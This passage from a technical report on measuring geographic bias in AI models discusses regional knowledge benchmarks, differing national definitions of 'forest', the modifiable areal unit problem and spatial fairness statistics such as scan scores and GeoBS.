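| Depends on the country | 77.7 / 69.7 | 76.2 / 71.6 | 75.9 / 67.7 |
| Regional, widely documented | 86.4 / 81.7 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 82.2 |
| Regional, mainly local sources | 75.2 / 63.3 | 72.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.8 |

In the original languages, these three models and GPT-5.4-mini scored an average of 14.5 points lower on locally documented facts than on widely documented ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, but a gap this large is unlikely to have disappeared completely.

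The gap exists partly because Romanou and colleagues defined the last group as questions whose answers English reference works don't reliably cover. They had GPT-5.5 sort the questions, and people who independently sorted a sample agreed with it 76% of the time.

The English translations help to explain the failures. If a model gets a question right in English but wrong in Twi, it probably has the knowledge and has trouble with the language. Some questions that aren't about any region show the same pattern, so Romanou and colleagues subtract one rate from the other:

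Δ = D(regional) − D(same everywhere)

Each D is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in English but not in the original language. For regional questions, this share ranged from 9% to 58% across models. The subtraction left at most about six percentage points. So when a model answered a regional question correctly only in English, the reason was mostly general difficulty with the original language.

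The stronger models more often had the opposite problem and did better in the original language. One explanation is that a model more easily retrieves what it learned from Yoruba text when the question is in Yoruba. Another is bad translation, since GPT-5.5 translated all the questions and nobody checked every translation. The first row of the table supports the second explanation, because Gemini scored 5.6 points higher in the original languages even on questions like mathematics, where local knowledge doesn't matter. Its advantage on locally documented facts was 11.9 points, about six points more. The same subtraction leaves about six points for GPT-5.5 and five for Claude. Translation errors may explain part of these remaining differences too, because the names of local dishes and instruments are hard to translate.

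If nearly all models fail a question in both languages, the most plausible cause is that they lack the knowledge. Romanou and colleagues found that 23 models together did no better than guessing in either language on 13.6% of the questions about regional facts. The share was over 30% in a few countries, and among countries with many questions, it was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, so someone who knows the country should read a sample before anyone concludes that the models lack the knowledge.

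Language is also a poor substitute for place. Asking questions in Spanish instead of English helped more than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay. A single score for Spanish would hide these differences.

### When place is mixed up with something else

*EuraGovExam* (Kim, Gil and colleagues, 2026) used over 8,000 scanned questions from civil service exams to test 28 models that can process images. The models received only an image of each question, in its original language and layout. Average accuracy was 57% for Taiwan, 52% for the European Union, 42% for South Korea, 38% for India and 35% for Japan.

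These results do not establish that models know less about Japan than about Taiwan. Japanese exam pages may have vertical text and small pronunciation guides beside the characters, which make them harder to read. The exams also differ in subject and difficulty, and the EU questions were official samples instead of past papers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these differences prevent firm conclusions about what caused the results.

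The results for individual models make it even less likely that a lack of knowledge explains the result for Japan. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 88% on the Japanese questions, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored only about 30%, while getting about 96% on the Taiwanese ones. A newer model is unlikely to have lost that much knowledge of Japan. It may have had trouble reading the pages, or it may not have given its answers in the required form, which the scoring program counted as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the two best models overall, scored lowest on the Indian questions, at just under 70%. Of the 50 questions that every model got wrong, 30 were Indian. Giving the models typed versions of the same questions would show how much of each gap comes from trouble reading the pages.

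In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to record features such as whether people danced or sang together, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' records. Most models did significantly worse on texts about North America and Oceania than on texts about other regions. The differences were small, and only the one for Oceania remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as text length.

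This doesn't contradict WorldBench. Ethnographies of North America are mostly about Indigenous peoples, who may be as poorly represented in training data as many African cultures. The World Bank's figures for the United States and Canada describe a very different population. The models were also given the text, so the task depended more on reading than on recall.

The seventh model, Perplexity Sonar, could search the web, but the researchers gave it only the names of the ritual and the culture and the details of the source, not the text. It did significantly better on European rituals than on those from any other region. The models that received the texts didn't show this advantage, which suggests that Sonar did better because it could find more information about European rituals, though this is only one model.

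## Checking whether categories fit what each region means by them

A model could recognise every wooded place on Earth and still mislead people about forests, because its definition of "forest" may differ from theirs. An evaluator who asks whether a model can identify what belongs to a category may be asking about coverage or definition. Coverage is how many of the category's members the model recognises, wherever they are. Definition is what makes something a member, and this may differ between people in different regions.

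### Why balanced data can leave definitions untouched

Liu and colleagues tested coverage by having GPT-4 guess the names of bays and valleys. The test relied on DBpedia's labels for which features were valleys, so it couldn't show whether people living nearby would call them valleys.

Janowicz uses "schema diversity" to mean differences in how people define categories. He distinguishes it from contradictory claims about facts, such as those about the disputed borders of Kashmir. Two people can disagree about where a border runs while meaning the same thing by "border". If they define "forest" differently, they can disagree about whether a piece of land is a forest even when they agree on every fact about it.

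Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs of wooded land from each of ten regions and pays a team in Vienna to label them. The sample is balanced across regions, but all 10,000 labels follow the Viennese team's idea of a forest.

Hiring people in each region to do the labelling helps only if the model also learns which region each label comes from. People in one region might call lightly wooded land forest, while people in another don't. If the photographs from the two regions look alike and the model isn't told where they come from, the best it can do is give "forest" a probability of about 50%, which fits neither region.

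Janowicz and colleagues argue that a generative model has to use one of many possible definitions of a concept like forest or poverty, so its output will suit some parts of society better than others.

### How far two definitions of "forest" overlap

More than 600 definitions of "forest" are in common use, and they contradict one another, according to *Diverse data! Diverse schemata?*, a short article that Janowicz co-wrote in 2022. The most widely used comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO's *Terms and definitions used in FRA 2010* defines a forest as more than half a hectare of land with trees over 5 metres tall and a canopy that covers more than 10% of the ground. Land with trees that could reach these thresholds also counts, but land that is mainly agricultural or urban doesn't.

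The UN's climate convention, the UNFCCC, gives ranges instead. The minimum area can be from 0.05 to 1 hectare, the minimum tree cover from 10 to 30% and the minimum height from 2 to 5 metres. Each country picks its own values for tree-planting projects that earn carbon credits. Myanmar chose 10% cover, according to its entry in the UNFCCC's *Designated National Authorities (DNA)* pages. South Africa chose 30%, according to its UNFCCC entry, and Sri Lanka chose 20%, according to the *Full list of DNAs*.

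Take eight invented plots of two hectares each, all with tall trees and no farms or buildings:

| Plot | Tree cover | Forest at 10%? | Forest at 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | No | No |
| B | 12% | Yes | No |
| C | 16% | Yes | No |
| D | 22% | Yes | No |
| E | 28% | Yes | No |
| F | 35% | Yes | Yes |
| G | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| H | 85% | Yes | Yes |

The overlap between two extensions is the number of members they share, divided by the number of things that belong to at least one of them:

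J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Statisticians call this the Jaccard coefficient. It is 1 if the extensions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Here three plots are forests under both thresholds and seven under at least one, so the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

A model that applied the 10% threshold perfectly would score 100% against Myanmar's definition but 50% against South Africa's, because it would label plots B, C, D and E as forests and South Africa's definition excludes them. A model that used Sri Lanka's 20% threshold would score 75% against both. Gaps in coverage don't explain the lower scores, since each model has data on all eight plots and estimates their tree cover correctly.

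How much the two definitions overlap depends on which plots are in the test set. They would match completely if every plot were dense rainforest, but would share no plots if every plot had between 10 and 30% tree cover. Testing only on dense forests would therefore hide a disagreement that matters a great deal in places with scattered trees.

*When is a forest a forest?* (Chazdon, Brancalion and colleagues, 2016) describes how FAO changed its definition of a forest, lowering the minimum tree cover from 20 to 10%, the minimum height from 7 to 5 metres and the minimum area from 1 to 0.5 hectares. This change alone added 300 million hectares, about 10%, to the estimate of the world's forests. Australia, where trees often grow far apart, gained 118 million hectares.

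Some definitions depend on things that a photograph doesn't show. A government can designate land as forest even if it currently has no trees. The definition FAO used in 2015 includes rubber plantations but excludes oil palm. On the Chinese island of Hainan, natural forest shrank by 22% between 1988 and 2005 while rubber and pulp plantations grew by more than 400%, so total forest cover didn't change. A chatbot could correctly report that total and still mislead someone who wanted to know whether the natural forest was still there.

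A country's official definition of "forest" may not match what its people mean by the word, and the country may have more than one official definition. For carbon projects, the Government of India proposed defining forest as land of at least 0.05 hectares with at least 15% tree cover. For its domestic figures, India counts land of more than one hectare with at least 10% cover, according to the news site Scroll's *India moves up to ninth place globally in total forest area*. A third of a hectare with 20% cover would therefore be forest only under the carbon proposal, and two hectares with 12% cover only under the domestic definition.

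### Categories that don't translate

The forest thresholds are all points on the same scale. Languages can also differ in the kinds of things they divide a landscape into, and ethnophysiography is the study of these differences. David Mark and Andrew Turk developed the field through their work with the Yindjibarndi people of north-western Australia, beginning with *Landscape Categories in Yindjibarndi* (2003).

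Watercourses in Yindjibarndi country are dry for most of the year. English speakers might call one a river or a creek, words that suggest flowing water. The Yindjibarndi word *wundu* refers to the channel, and other words describe the water that sometimes runs along it. A *yinda* is a permanent pool, which is spiritually important as well as a source of water. *Marnda* covers much of what English speakers divide into hills and mountains.

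An evaluator who translates "river" as *wundu* and then asks Yindjibarndi speakers to check a model's labels assumes that the two categories match. It is safer to show speakers photographs, or walk through the landscape with them, and ask what they call each feature. The evaluator can then compute the overlap between each English category and each Yindjibarndi one. If "river" overlaps only partly with every Yindjibarndi category, no single Yindjibarndi word is an accurate translation.

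People also differ in how finely they divide things. Chazdon and colleagues note that Indigenous forest dwellers and shifting cultivators around the world classify stages of forest regrowth by how they can manage each one. FAO's category "other naturally regenerated forest" combines logged forests, forests recovering from fire and forests growing back on old farmland, and accounts for 65% of the world's forest cover. A model that had learned only FAO's category could label all this land correctly and still be of little use to a farmer deciding which patch to clear.

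The same problem affects ontologies, which are formal lists of categories and the relations between them. *Bias in ontologies* (2021) gives the example of a database with a single category for foreign nationals, where another might separate refugees, economic migrants and people who moved to join a spouse. It also argues that when a word's meaning varies between countries that share a language, a team with one nationality, language and culture is quite likely to build in its own meaning, and that a multilingual team is less likely to. This is sensible advice, but one team member can't represent everyone in their country.

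### Testing a model against each region's labels

Asking people takes time, so evaluators should begin with categories whose meanings are likely to vary by region. The Dollar Street study found little regional disagreement about household objects, but disagreement is more likely about land, food, family and poverty. The evaluator recruits people in each region, asks them to define the category in their own words, and has them all label the same items. Many of the items should be borderline cases, because nearly everyone will agree on clear ones, such as calling plot H a forest.

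Suppose ten people in region X and ten in region Y see a photograph of plot D, which has 22% tree cover. Nine people in X call it a forest, but only two in Y do. The evaluator can then take every possible pair of people and count how many pairs gave the same answer:

| Pair | Pairs that agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both from X | 36 of 45 | 80% |
| Both from Y | 29 of 45 | 64% |
| One from each | 26 of 100 | 26% |

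People mostly agree with others from their own region and disagree with people from the other one, which suggests that the regions use the word differently. If agreement were around 50% in all three rows, the word would be vague for this plot, and region would explain little. One photograph isn't enough to tell, so the evaluator should average over many. Randomly reassigning people to regions many times then shows how large a difference could arise by chance.

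Most datasets store only the majority answer. Eleven of the 20 people called plot D a forest, so the stored label would be "forest", even though eight of the ten people in Y disagreed. If the evaluator had recruited 20 people in Y instead of ten, and they had split in the same proportions, the label would have been "not forest". A majority label can therefore depend on how many people the evaluator recruits in each place.

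It is better to publish the shares, 90% for X and 20% for Y, and score the model against each region separately. The evaluator should first ask the model about each item without naming a region, to see whose definition its answers follow, and then ask again with the region named, to see whether the answers change. A model that always calls plot D a forest, even when the question names Y, has learned X's meaning and doesn't adjust it.

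Disagreement within a region also limits how well any model can score. On plot D, a model can agree with at most 80% of the people in Y, by giving the majority's answer. A score of 75% against individual labels in Y would therefore be close to the best possible.

### Regional meanings in Chinese

*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models understand Chinese expressions as people in five places use them. One expression literally means "kick a ball", but in Malaysia and Singapore it can also refer to Milo, a chocolate malt drink. Native speakers from each place wrote the questions, and 2,607 remained after three linguists reviewed them. Each question describes a conversation and offers several responses, and the model must pick all the correct ones and no others.

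The table compares the average score of 11 models with the best model's score in each region and with people's scores.

| Region | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% | 83.4% |
| Mainland China | 58.1% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

People scored about as well on the Singaporean questions as on the Malaysian ones, so harder questions probably don't explain the models' trouble with Singapore. In the other four regions, the best model came within five points of people's scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best in Taiwan, Malaysia and Hong Kong, and GPT-5.1 did best in mainland China and Singapore. Newer models from both companies may have narrowed the gap for Singapore.

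The averages are harder to interpret because they include small models with erratic scores. SEA-LION, a model designed for Southeast Asia, got 74.2% for Taiwan and 8.5% for Hong Kong. A question with three options has seven possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 14% of the time. The Hong Kong score is below that, so it may reflect trouble with the format as well as with Cantonese.

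Telling the models to answer as a regional expert helped in 20 of 25 combinations of model and region. The largest average gain was under four points, so the models had some knowledge they didn't use without the instruction, but this probably doesn't explain most of their errors.

The researchers also asked one model, GLM-4-32B, to explain the regional terms. When it answered questions about mainland China wrongly, its explanations were still correct about half the time. A model may therefore define a word correctly and still misapply it, which is a good reason to collect labels as well as definitions.

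RegioZH has a single answer key for each question, so it can't show how much people within Singapore disagree. The kappa of 0.762 that Zheng and colleagues report measures only how far the three linguists agreed, before discussing their differences, on whether to keep, revise or drop each question. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Regional vocabulary in Spanish

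RegioZH tests knowledge of what an expression means in a region. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, instead tested knowledge of which words a country uses for a given thing. The correct answers came from a database in which local linguists had marked the main words in each country for 934 concepts. The main word for a car is *coche* in Spain, while the main words in Argentina are *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*.

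Kawasaki scored multiple-choice answers by the Jaccard coefficient, adjusted for lucky guesses:

adjusted J = (J − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is roughly the overlap expected from choosing the same number of words at random. The database lists six words for a car. If a model picks *auto* and *carro* for Argentina, its picks and the linguists' list contain four different words between them and share one, so J is 0.25. The expected J for two random words is also about 0.25, so the adjusted score is zero. If the model picks *auto* and *automóvil*, J is 0.67 and the adjusted score is 0.56.

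The best of the ten models, GPT-4o, averaged only 0.35. All ten were small or older models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. Nine did best on Spain, and all ten did worst on Chile, where they scored between 0.13 and 0.15. Chile had the fourth-largest amount of web text in a collection of regional Spanish, so a shortage of data doesn't readily explain its result. Kawasaki notes that Chile's vocabulary is unusually different from Spain's.

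There may also be a problem with the Chilean answer key. In a second test, the models had to say yes or no to one word at a time, and random guessing would score about 0.5 out of 1. GPT-4o scored 0.41 for Chile and at least 0.61 for each of the other countries, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 0.47 for Chile and at least 0.65 elsewhere. A model that simply didn't know the Chilean words should score about 0.5, not lower. The models may have been applying other countries' usage to Chile, or some of the labels in the answer key may be wrong. Kawasaki acknowledges that quirks in the labels may contribute to differences between countries.

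The question format also changed the ranking. Equatorial Guinea came last on average in the yes-or-no test and third in the multiple-choice test. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never answered yes, so its low scores on the yes-or-no test are weak evidence of which countries' words it knew.

Neither study tests where a category's boundary lies. Asking whether people in Bogotá say *carro* or *coche* assumes that they and people in Madrid are naming the same set of vehicles. To test the boundary, an evaluator would have to show both groups pick-up trucks, minibuses and three-wheelers and ask which are cars.

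### When a common definition is better

Local definitions make it harder to pool data. If someone adds Myanmar's forest area, measured at 10% cover, to South Africa's, measured at 30%, the total doesn't correspond to any definition. FAO material argues for a single definition of forest to avoid incompatible monitoring and reporting. Local definitions can also make a model less accurate. *Diverse data! Diverse schemata?* points out that accuracy falls as the number of categories grows if the amount of training data stays the same. A developer who splits 10,000 labelled images evenly among five regional definitions has only 2,000 for each.

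But accuracy depends on the labels used to score it. The model that applied the 10% threshold perfectly showed no errors until it was scored with labels from a country that uses a different threshold. Some of the accuracy that a developer loses by adding local definitions may never have existed for people in the regions that use them.

For categories like forest, datasets can avoid much of the conflict by storing measurements. If the record for plot D gives its cover, tree height and area, anyone can apply any threshold later. But measurements won't settle whether a pool is sacred. For such cases, *Diverse data! Diverse schemata?* suggests keeping separate local categories and recording how they relate, though in 2022 its authors knew of no large industrial system that did this.

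People within a region also disagree, so a regional label can leave out a minority's meaning just as a global one can. Kawasaki treated each country as uniform, although vocabulary also varies between city and countryside and between social groups. If people in a region split evenly over plot D, there is no shared regional meaning for the model to match, and the evaluator should report the split. When agreement is low, it is worth checking whether groups such as foresters and farmers each agree among themselves.

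The case for a common definition is strongest where money or legal rights depend on the category. Chazdon and colleagues report that Uganda, Ghana, Peru and several other countries raised the minimum tree cover in their definitions of forest so that more land would qualify for internationally funded planting. Small woods and sparsely wooded land no longer counted as forest. Few of the planting projects went ahead, so the land was left easier to convert to other uses. Similarly, a government shouldn't be able to reduce its refugee count by redefining "refugee".

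Even then, a definition chosen for one purpose may serve another badly. FAO designed its definition to keep track of land for timber, so forests in Tanzania could lose 88% of their trees without being recorded as deforested. Chazdon and colleagues therefore recommend choosing definitions to suit each purpose. A chatbot often can't tell a user's purpose, but it can state which definition it uses, and evaluators should give it credit for doing so. For example, the answer "plot D is forest by Myanmar's threshold but not by South Africa's" is correct in both countries.

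## Measuring gaps within and across national borders

Most tests of geographic bias compare countries, partly because countries are easy to compare. Governments publish population and income figures by country, many web addresses end in a country code, and most readers know roughly where a country such as Kenya is. The country is also the right unit for many questions about matters such as visas and income tax, because the answers change at the border.

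*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) is a typical country-by-country test. People from 27 countries rated how well pictures from two image generators reflected their surroundings when the prompt didn't name a country. On a scale from 1 to 5, only the United States (3.35) and India (3.23) scored above 3, and Greece scored lowest at 1.94. India has one score for about 1.4 billion people, so the test can't show whether the pictures looked as familiar in a Himalayan village as in Mumbai.

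A national average also depends on the share of test questions about each region, and it doesn't show gaps between regions. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 90% of questions about a country's capital region and 50% of questions about the rest. The national score is 60% if a quarter of the questions are about the capital region and 80% if three-quarters are, although the gap is 40 points in both cases.

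### The modifiable areal unit problem

Using areas smaller than countries helps, but the result then depends on how the evaluator draws them. Suppose four neighbouring places form a square, with equal numbers of test questions about each, and a model has these accuracies:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| South | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The same model answers produce different gaps depending on how the evaluator merges the four places. Merging the two northern places and the two southern ones gives both areas an average of 0.5, so the gap is 0. Merging the two western places and the two eastern ones gives averages of 0.9 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.8.

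This dependence of a spatial statistic on the size and shape of the areas is called the modifiable areal unit problem. Statisticians described it in 1934, according to *Position* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024), a paper on fairness and location. The paper gives gerrymandering as an everyday example, since politicians can change who wins an election by redrawing districts without changing any votes.

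*S-maup* (Duque, Laniado and Polo, 2018) distinguishes a zoning effect from a scale effect. The zoning effect comes from moving the boundaries while keeping the number of areas the same, as when the evaluator merges places by column instead of by row. The scale effect comes from changing the size of the areas, and therefore their number. In the example, the gap between the four separate places is 0.8, but it disappears when the evaluator merges them by row.

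Duque and colleagues tested the general effect of merging by simulating maps with 25 to 900 areas and repeatedly merging neighbouring areas at random. The overall mean hardly changed, but the variance, which measures how much areas differ from one another, changed a lot. It changed less when neighbouring areas had similar values, since averaging similar values loses little information. If places have unrelated values with the same variance, averaging *m* of them divides the variance by *m*, so merging places in groups of four halves the typical difference from the mean.

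### Why the geo-guessing gap shrank

The 2024 geo-guessing test shows the same pattern. The text-only GPT-4's accuracy on World Heritage Sites differed by up to 0.43 between countries but by only up to 0.133 between UNESCO's five regions. Liu and colleagues concluded that disparities might become smaller at larger geographic scales. The smaller gap need not mean that GPT-4 treats larger regions more fairly, because both calculations used the same answers.

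The regional averages hide large differences between countries. In the Europe and North America region, which scored 36%, France scored 50% and Switzerland 17%. Chile had the lowest score of any listed country, although its region, Latin America and the Caribbean, had the highest regional score.

The two ranges also cover different sites. Only ten countries had enough sites for the country comparison, and none of them is in Africa or the Arab States. The regional comparison includes both regions, and the Arab States ranked last.

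Chance may explain much of the rest. If GPT-4 had the same 38% chance of naming each site, ten countries with 15 sites each would still typically show a range of about 39 points. With 40 sites each, the range would be about 24 points. For five regions with 196 sites each, it would be only about 8. To find out whether larger areas really have smaller gaps, an evaluator would have to use the same sites at both scales and subtract the differences expected by chance.

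### Units other than countries

No unit avoids the modifiable areal unit problem, but some suit a given question better than others.

| Unit | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Provinces or states | Laws, services and reputations that vary within a country | Very unequal sizes: Guangdong has more people than Germany |
| Urban and rural areas | Gaps between city and countryside that recur in many countries | Governments define "urban" differently |
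| Grid cells | Comparing areas of equal size, whatever the political borders | Many cells are nearly empty, and few people know which cell they live in |
| Language areas | Failures that depend on the language people use | Speakers of different languages often live side by side |
| Types of geographic feature | Checking whether a model knows valleys as well as cities | A score for valleys doesn't show where the unknown valleys are |

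An evaluator should match the unit to the complaint or to the suspected cause. If farmers complain that a crop adviser fails them, comparing urban with rural areas makes more sense than comparing provinces. An evaluator could also combine units, for example by comparing one province's lakes with another's, so that a province with many obscure lakes doesn't look worse than one with a few famous cities.

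Grid cells drawn in degrees cover less area toward the poles. A cell one degree wide measures about 111 km from west to east at the equator, but only 56 km at the latitude of Oslo. An equal-area grid avoids this problem.

### Ratings of Chinese provinces

Province-level tests can reveal differences that a country-level test would miss. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (Di, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on all 34 of China's provincial-level regions.

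The models rated the residents of each region from 1 to 5 on four warmth traits, such as friendliness, and four competence traits, such as intelligence. For every model and trait, the highest-rated region scored at least one point more than the lowest, and the largest difference was three points. The average standard deviation across regions was smallest for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.43) and largest for GLM-5.2 (0.66).

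The models also chose between two candidates who differed only in their home region, in tasks about education, work and social life. Di and colleagues compared every pair of regions in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the candidate listed first. A region's score was the share of comparisons it won. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another won none.

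These results show how consistent the preferences were, but not how strong. If a model followed a strict ranking of the 34 regions, the standard deviation of the scores would be 0.30, the highest possible. Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 all reached 0.30 on every education task. But a model that slightly favours one region and a model that strongly favours it would both choose the candidate from that region every time. Letting the models answer that the candidates were equally good would help to separate slight preferences from strong ones.

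Across the 31 mainland regions, competence ratings had an average correlation of 0.81 with a region's GDP and 0.68 with income per person, while warmth ratings had weak negative correlations with both. GDP here means total output, so its higher correlation may partly reflect that provinces with more people appear more often in training text. The rankings were similar when the researchers gave the task in English, with correlations of at least 0.75 between the two languages.

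Ratings and choices like these don't measure knowledge. The study also didn't compare provinces with foreign countries, so it can't show whether the gaps within China are larger than those between China and other countries.

### Pictures of US states

Naming a smaller place in the prompt, such as a state instead of a country, can change the conclusion about what an image model is able to depict. *AI's Blind Spots* tested FLUX.1-schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and found that the prompt "USA" mostly produced city streets. Each model made 15,150 street-view pictures, 150 each for "USA", every state and every state capital.

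Another model, DINOv2, turned each picture into a list of numbers describing its contents. The researchers then computed a Fréchet distance between the sets of pictures for two places:

d = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the average lists for the two places, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are matrices that describe how the pictures vary around those averages. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero if the two places have the same average and the same matrix.

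| | Closest state to "USA" | Farthest state from "USA" |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | New Jersey (332) | Hawaii (2,595) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Illinois (414) | Arizona (3,353) |

When the prompt named a state, the pictures often resembled those of nearby states. For example, FLUX.1-schnell's pictures of Arizona, Nevada, New Mexico and Utah formed one group, and those of Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont formed another. An evaluator who tested only "USA" might have wrongly concluded that the models couldn't draw a desert town.

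The image models made the same kind of mistake with some small state capitals. FLUX.1-schnell gave Frankfort, Montpelier and Pierre European architecture, and Stable Diffusion gave Olympia buildings that looked ancient Greek. These names all have European associations. A score for the whole state of Washington would not have revealed the error in Olympia.

The distances don't measure accuracy, because the researchers didn't compare the pictures with photographs of the real places, and some states, such as Hawaii and New Jersey, should look different from each other. A preference for cities doesn't fully explain the distances, because California and Florida, where most people live in urban areas, were among the five states farthest from "USA" for FLUX.1-schnell. Small differences in distance may not mean much, because 150 pictures are few for estimating variation in several hundred numbers.

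### Averaging over many partitions

If every set of boundaries is somewhat arbitrary, an evaluator can use many of them. In *Fairness by “Where”*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) divide a map into different numbers of rows and columns, compute how much a model's accuracy varies between cells in each division, and average the results. In the square of four places, the variance is 0.16 for the two columns, 0 for the two rows and 0.16 for the four separate places. The average is about 0.107, so the evaluator can no longer make the gap disappear by choosing rows.

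Xie and colleagues also used this idea to train a small neural network to identify crops in satellite images of California's Central Valley. They divided the map in 24 ways and added up the average performance gap from each. Ordinary training gave a total of 1.379. Training for fairness on a single division into four strips reduced it only to 1.356, while training on randomly chosen divisions reduced it to 1.094. Overall performance stayed about the same.

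Levelling down can happen here too. When the researchers tried to make the network fair from the start of training, one version of the gap measure fell even further than with their main method, but the network became much worse at identifying crops. They dismissed this result as "fair but poor".

The average can also mislead when some places have far more data than others. In *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) built two maps with 10,000 outcomes each, half of them positive. Every location on the first map had the same chance of a positive outcome, while the left half of the second had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. The fair map scored worse, at 0.0522 compared with 0.0431 for the unfair one.

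The fair map's answers were unevenly spread, so some cells contained only a few. If a model is right half the time everywhere, chance adds a variance of 0.25/*n* to a cell's accuracy, where *n* is the number of answers in the cell. That is 0.0625 for four answers and 0.000625 for 400. A few nearly empty cells can therefore outweigh a real difference between well-covered regions.

### Scanning for local hotspots

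To avoid this problem, Sacharidis and colleagues adapted a method that epidemiologists use to find disease clusters. The evaluator compares the results inside each candidate region with the results everywhere else, and asks whether two different rates explain the data much better than one rate for the whole map. Their tests concern decisions such as mortgage approvals, but the same calculation works for right and wrong answers:

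score = L(inside) + L(outside) − L(whole map)

L = r ln(r/n) + w ln(w/n)

Here *r* is the number of right answers, *w* is the number of wrong ones and *n* is their total. Terms with a count of zero are zero. Suppose a model gave 600 right answers out of 1,000 over the whole map, and the evaluator checks two regions:

| Region | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to variance | Scan score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
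| A | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.36 | 4.6 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.04 | 9.0 |

Region A looks nine times worse by variance, but five wrong answers in a row are not very surprising when a map has many small regions. The scan score is higher for region B, where the evidence is stronger. Sacharidis and colleagues found the same problem in real data, where an area in Iowa with just five outcomes, all negative, tied for the largest contribution to the average variance.

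A high score could still arise by luck, especially if the evaluator checks thousands of regions. To test for this, evaluators usually shuffle the right and wrong answers among the locations, scan the shuffled map and record its highest score. If they do this 999 times and four shuffled maps score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Because each shuffled map goes through the same search, the p-value accounts for the number of regions checked.

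Shuffling assumes that answers are independent apart from any bias, but answers for nearby places often aren't. Ten photographs of one street may all fail because of the same unusual street sign. *Scan Statistics Adjusted for Global Spatial Autocorrelation* warns that ignoring this similarity between neighbours makes p-values too low and produces false hotspots. It recommends estimating the similarity across the whole map and removing it before scanning. *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2021) also criticises fairness tests that treat samples as independent.

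A real hotspot also doesn't prove unfair treatment, because the questions about that region may be harder. The evaluator still chooses which regions to scan, and a scan that uses only large squares could miss a problem in a narrow valley.

### Activity spaces

All these methods assign each person or test item to one location, but people move around. In *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) consider the places where someone regularly spends time. Their example is a model that approves 40% of loans for people who share a place of worship, a discount supermarket and a residential block, but 60% for everyone else. Comparing approval rates by home address might miss this gap, because most residents of the block may not belong to the group.

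The method looks for places where a person stops repeatedly. It assigns each person up to eight grid cells, ranked by the number of different days spent in each, and then scans every combination of cells found in at least one person's set. The researchers repeated this with 40 grids in different positions, with cells 50 to 1,000 metres wide, so that the results would depend less on the cell boundaries.

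They tested it on 100,000 simulated people in Atlanta, using thousands of datasets in which they had changed the outcomes of a known group. With 400 people in the group and a 40-point difference in outcomes, combining all the grids detected unfairness in 99.8% of datasets. In those datasets it found 93% of the affected people on average, but only 19% of the people it flagged were affected. Smaller cells were more precise but found less of the group. Using many grids therefore makes unfairness easier to detect but doesn't show exactly where it is.

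Few people who evaluate a chatbot will have records of its users' movements, and collecting them would raise serious privacy problems. The method is more relevant to models that already use such records, for example to score loan applicants. Lettich and colleagues used only simulated movements, so it is unclear how well the method works on real ones.

### How GeoBS works

*GeoBS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a set of scores for any model whose answers have locations and can be marked. It starts with a performance map, a list of locations with a mark for the model's answer at each one, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A region of interest is a group of points on this map, in practice all the points within a chosen distance of a centre. The evaluator divides each region into patches that don't overlap.

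There are three ways to divide a region, and each tests for a different pattern:

- A grid of squares tests whether bad results are concentrated in particular spots.
- Rings around the centre test whether results change with distance.
- Sectors, like slices of a cake, test whether results change with direction.

The relative-entropy score compares the mix of right and wrong answers in each patch with the mix in the whole region, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

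γ(N) = Σ (nₖ / n) D(h(N)‖h(Pₖ))

N is the region, with *n* points, and Pₖ is one of its patches, with nₖ points. h(N) and h(Pₖ) are the shares of right and wrong answers in the region and the patch. The score is zero if every patch has the same accuracy. To get a global score, the evaluator averages the regions' scores, usually weighting them by number of points. Wang and colleagues also allow other weights, such as population.

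Suppose a region has 100 satellite images in four square patches of 25, and the model classifies 60 of them correctly:

| Patch | Right | Wrong | Divergence from the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest | 20 | 5 | 0.105 |
| Northeast | 20 | 5 | 0.105 |
| Southwest | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Southeast | 5 | 20 | 0.382 |

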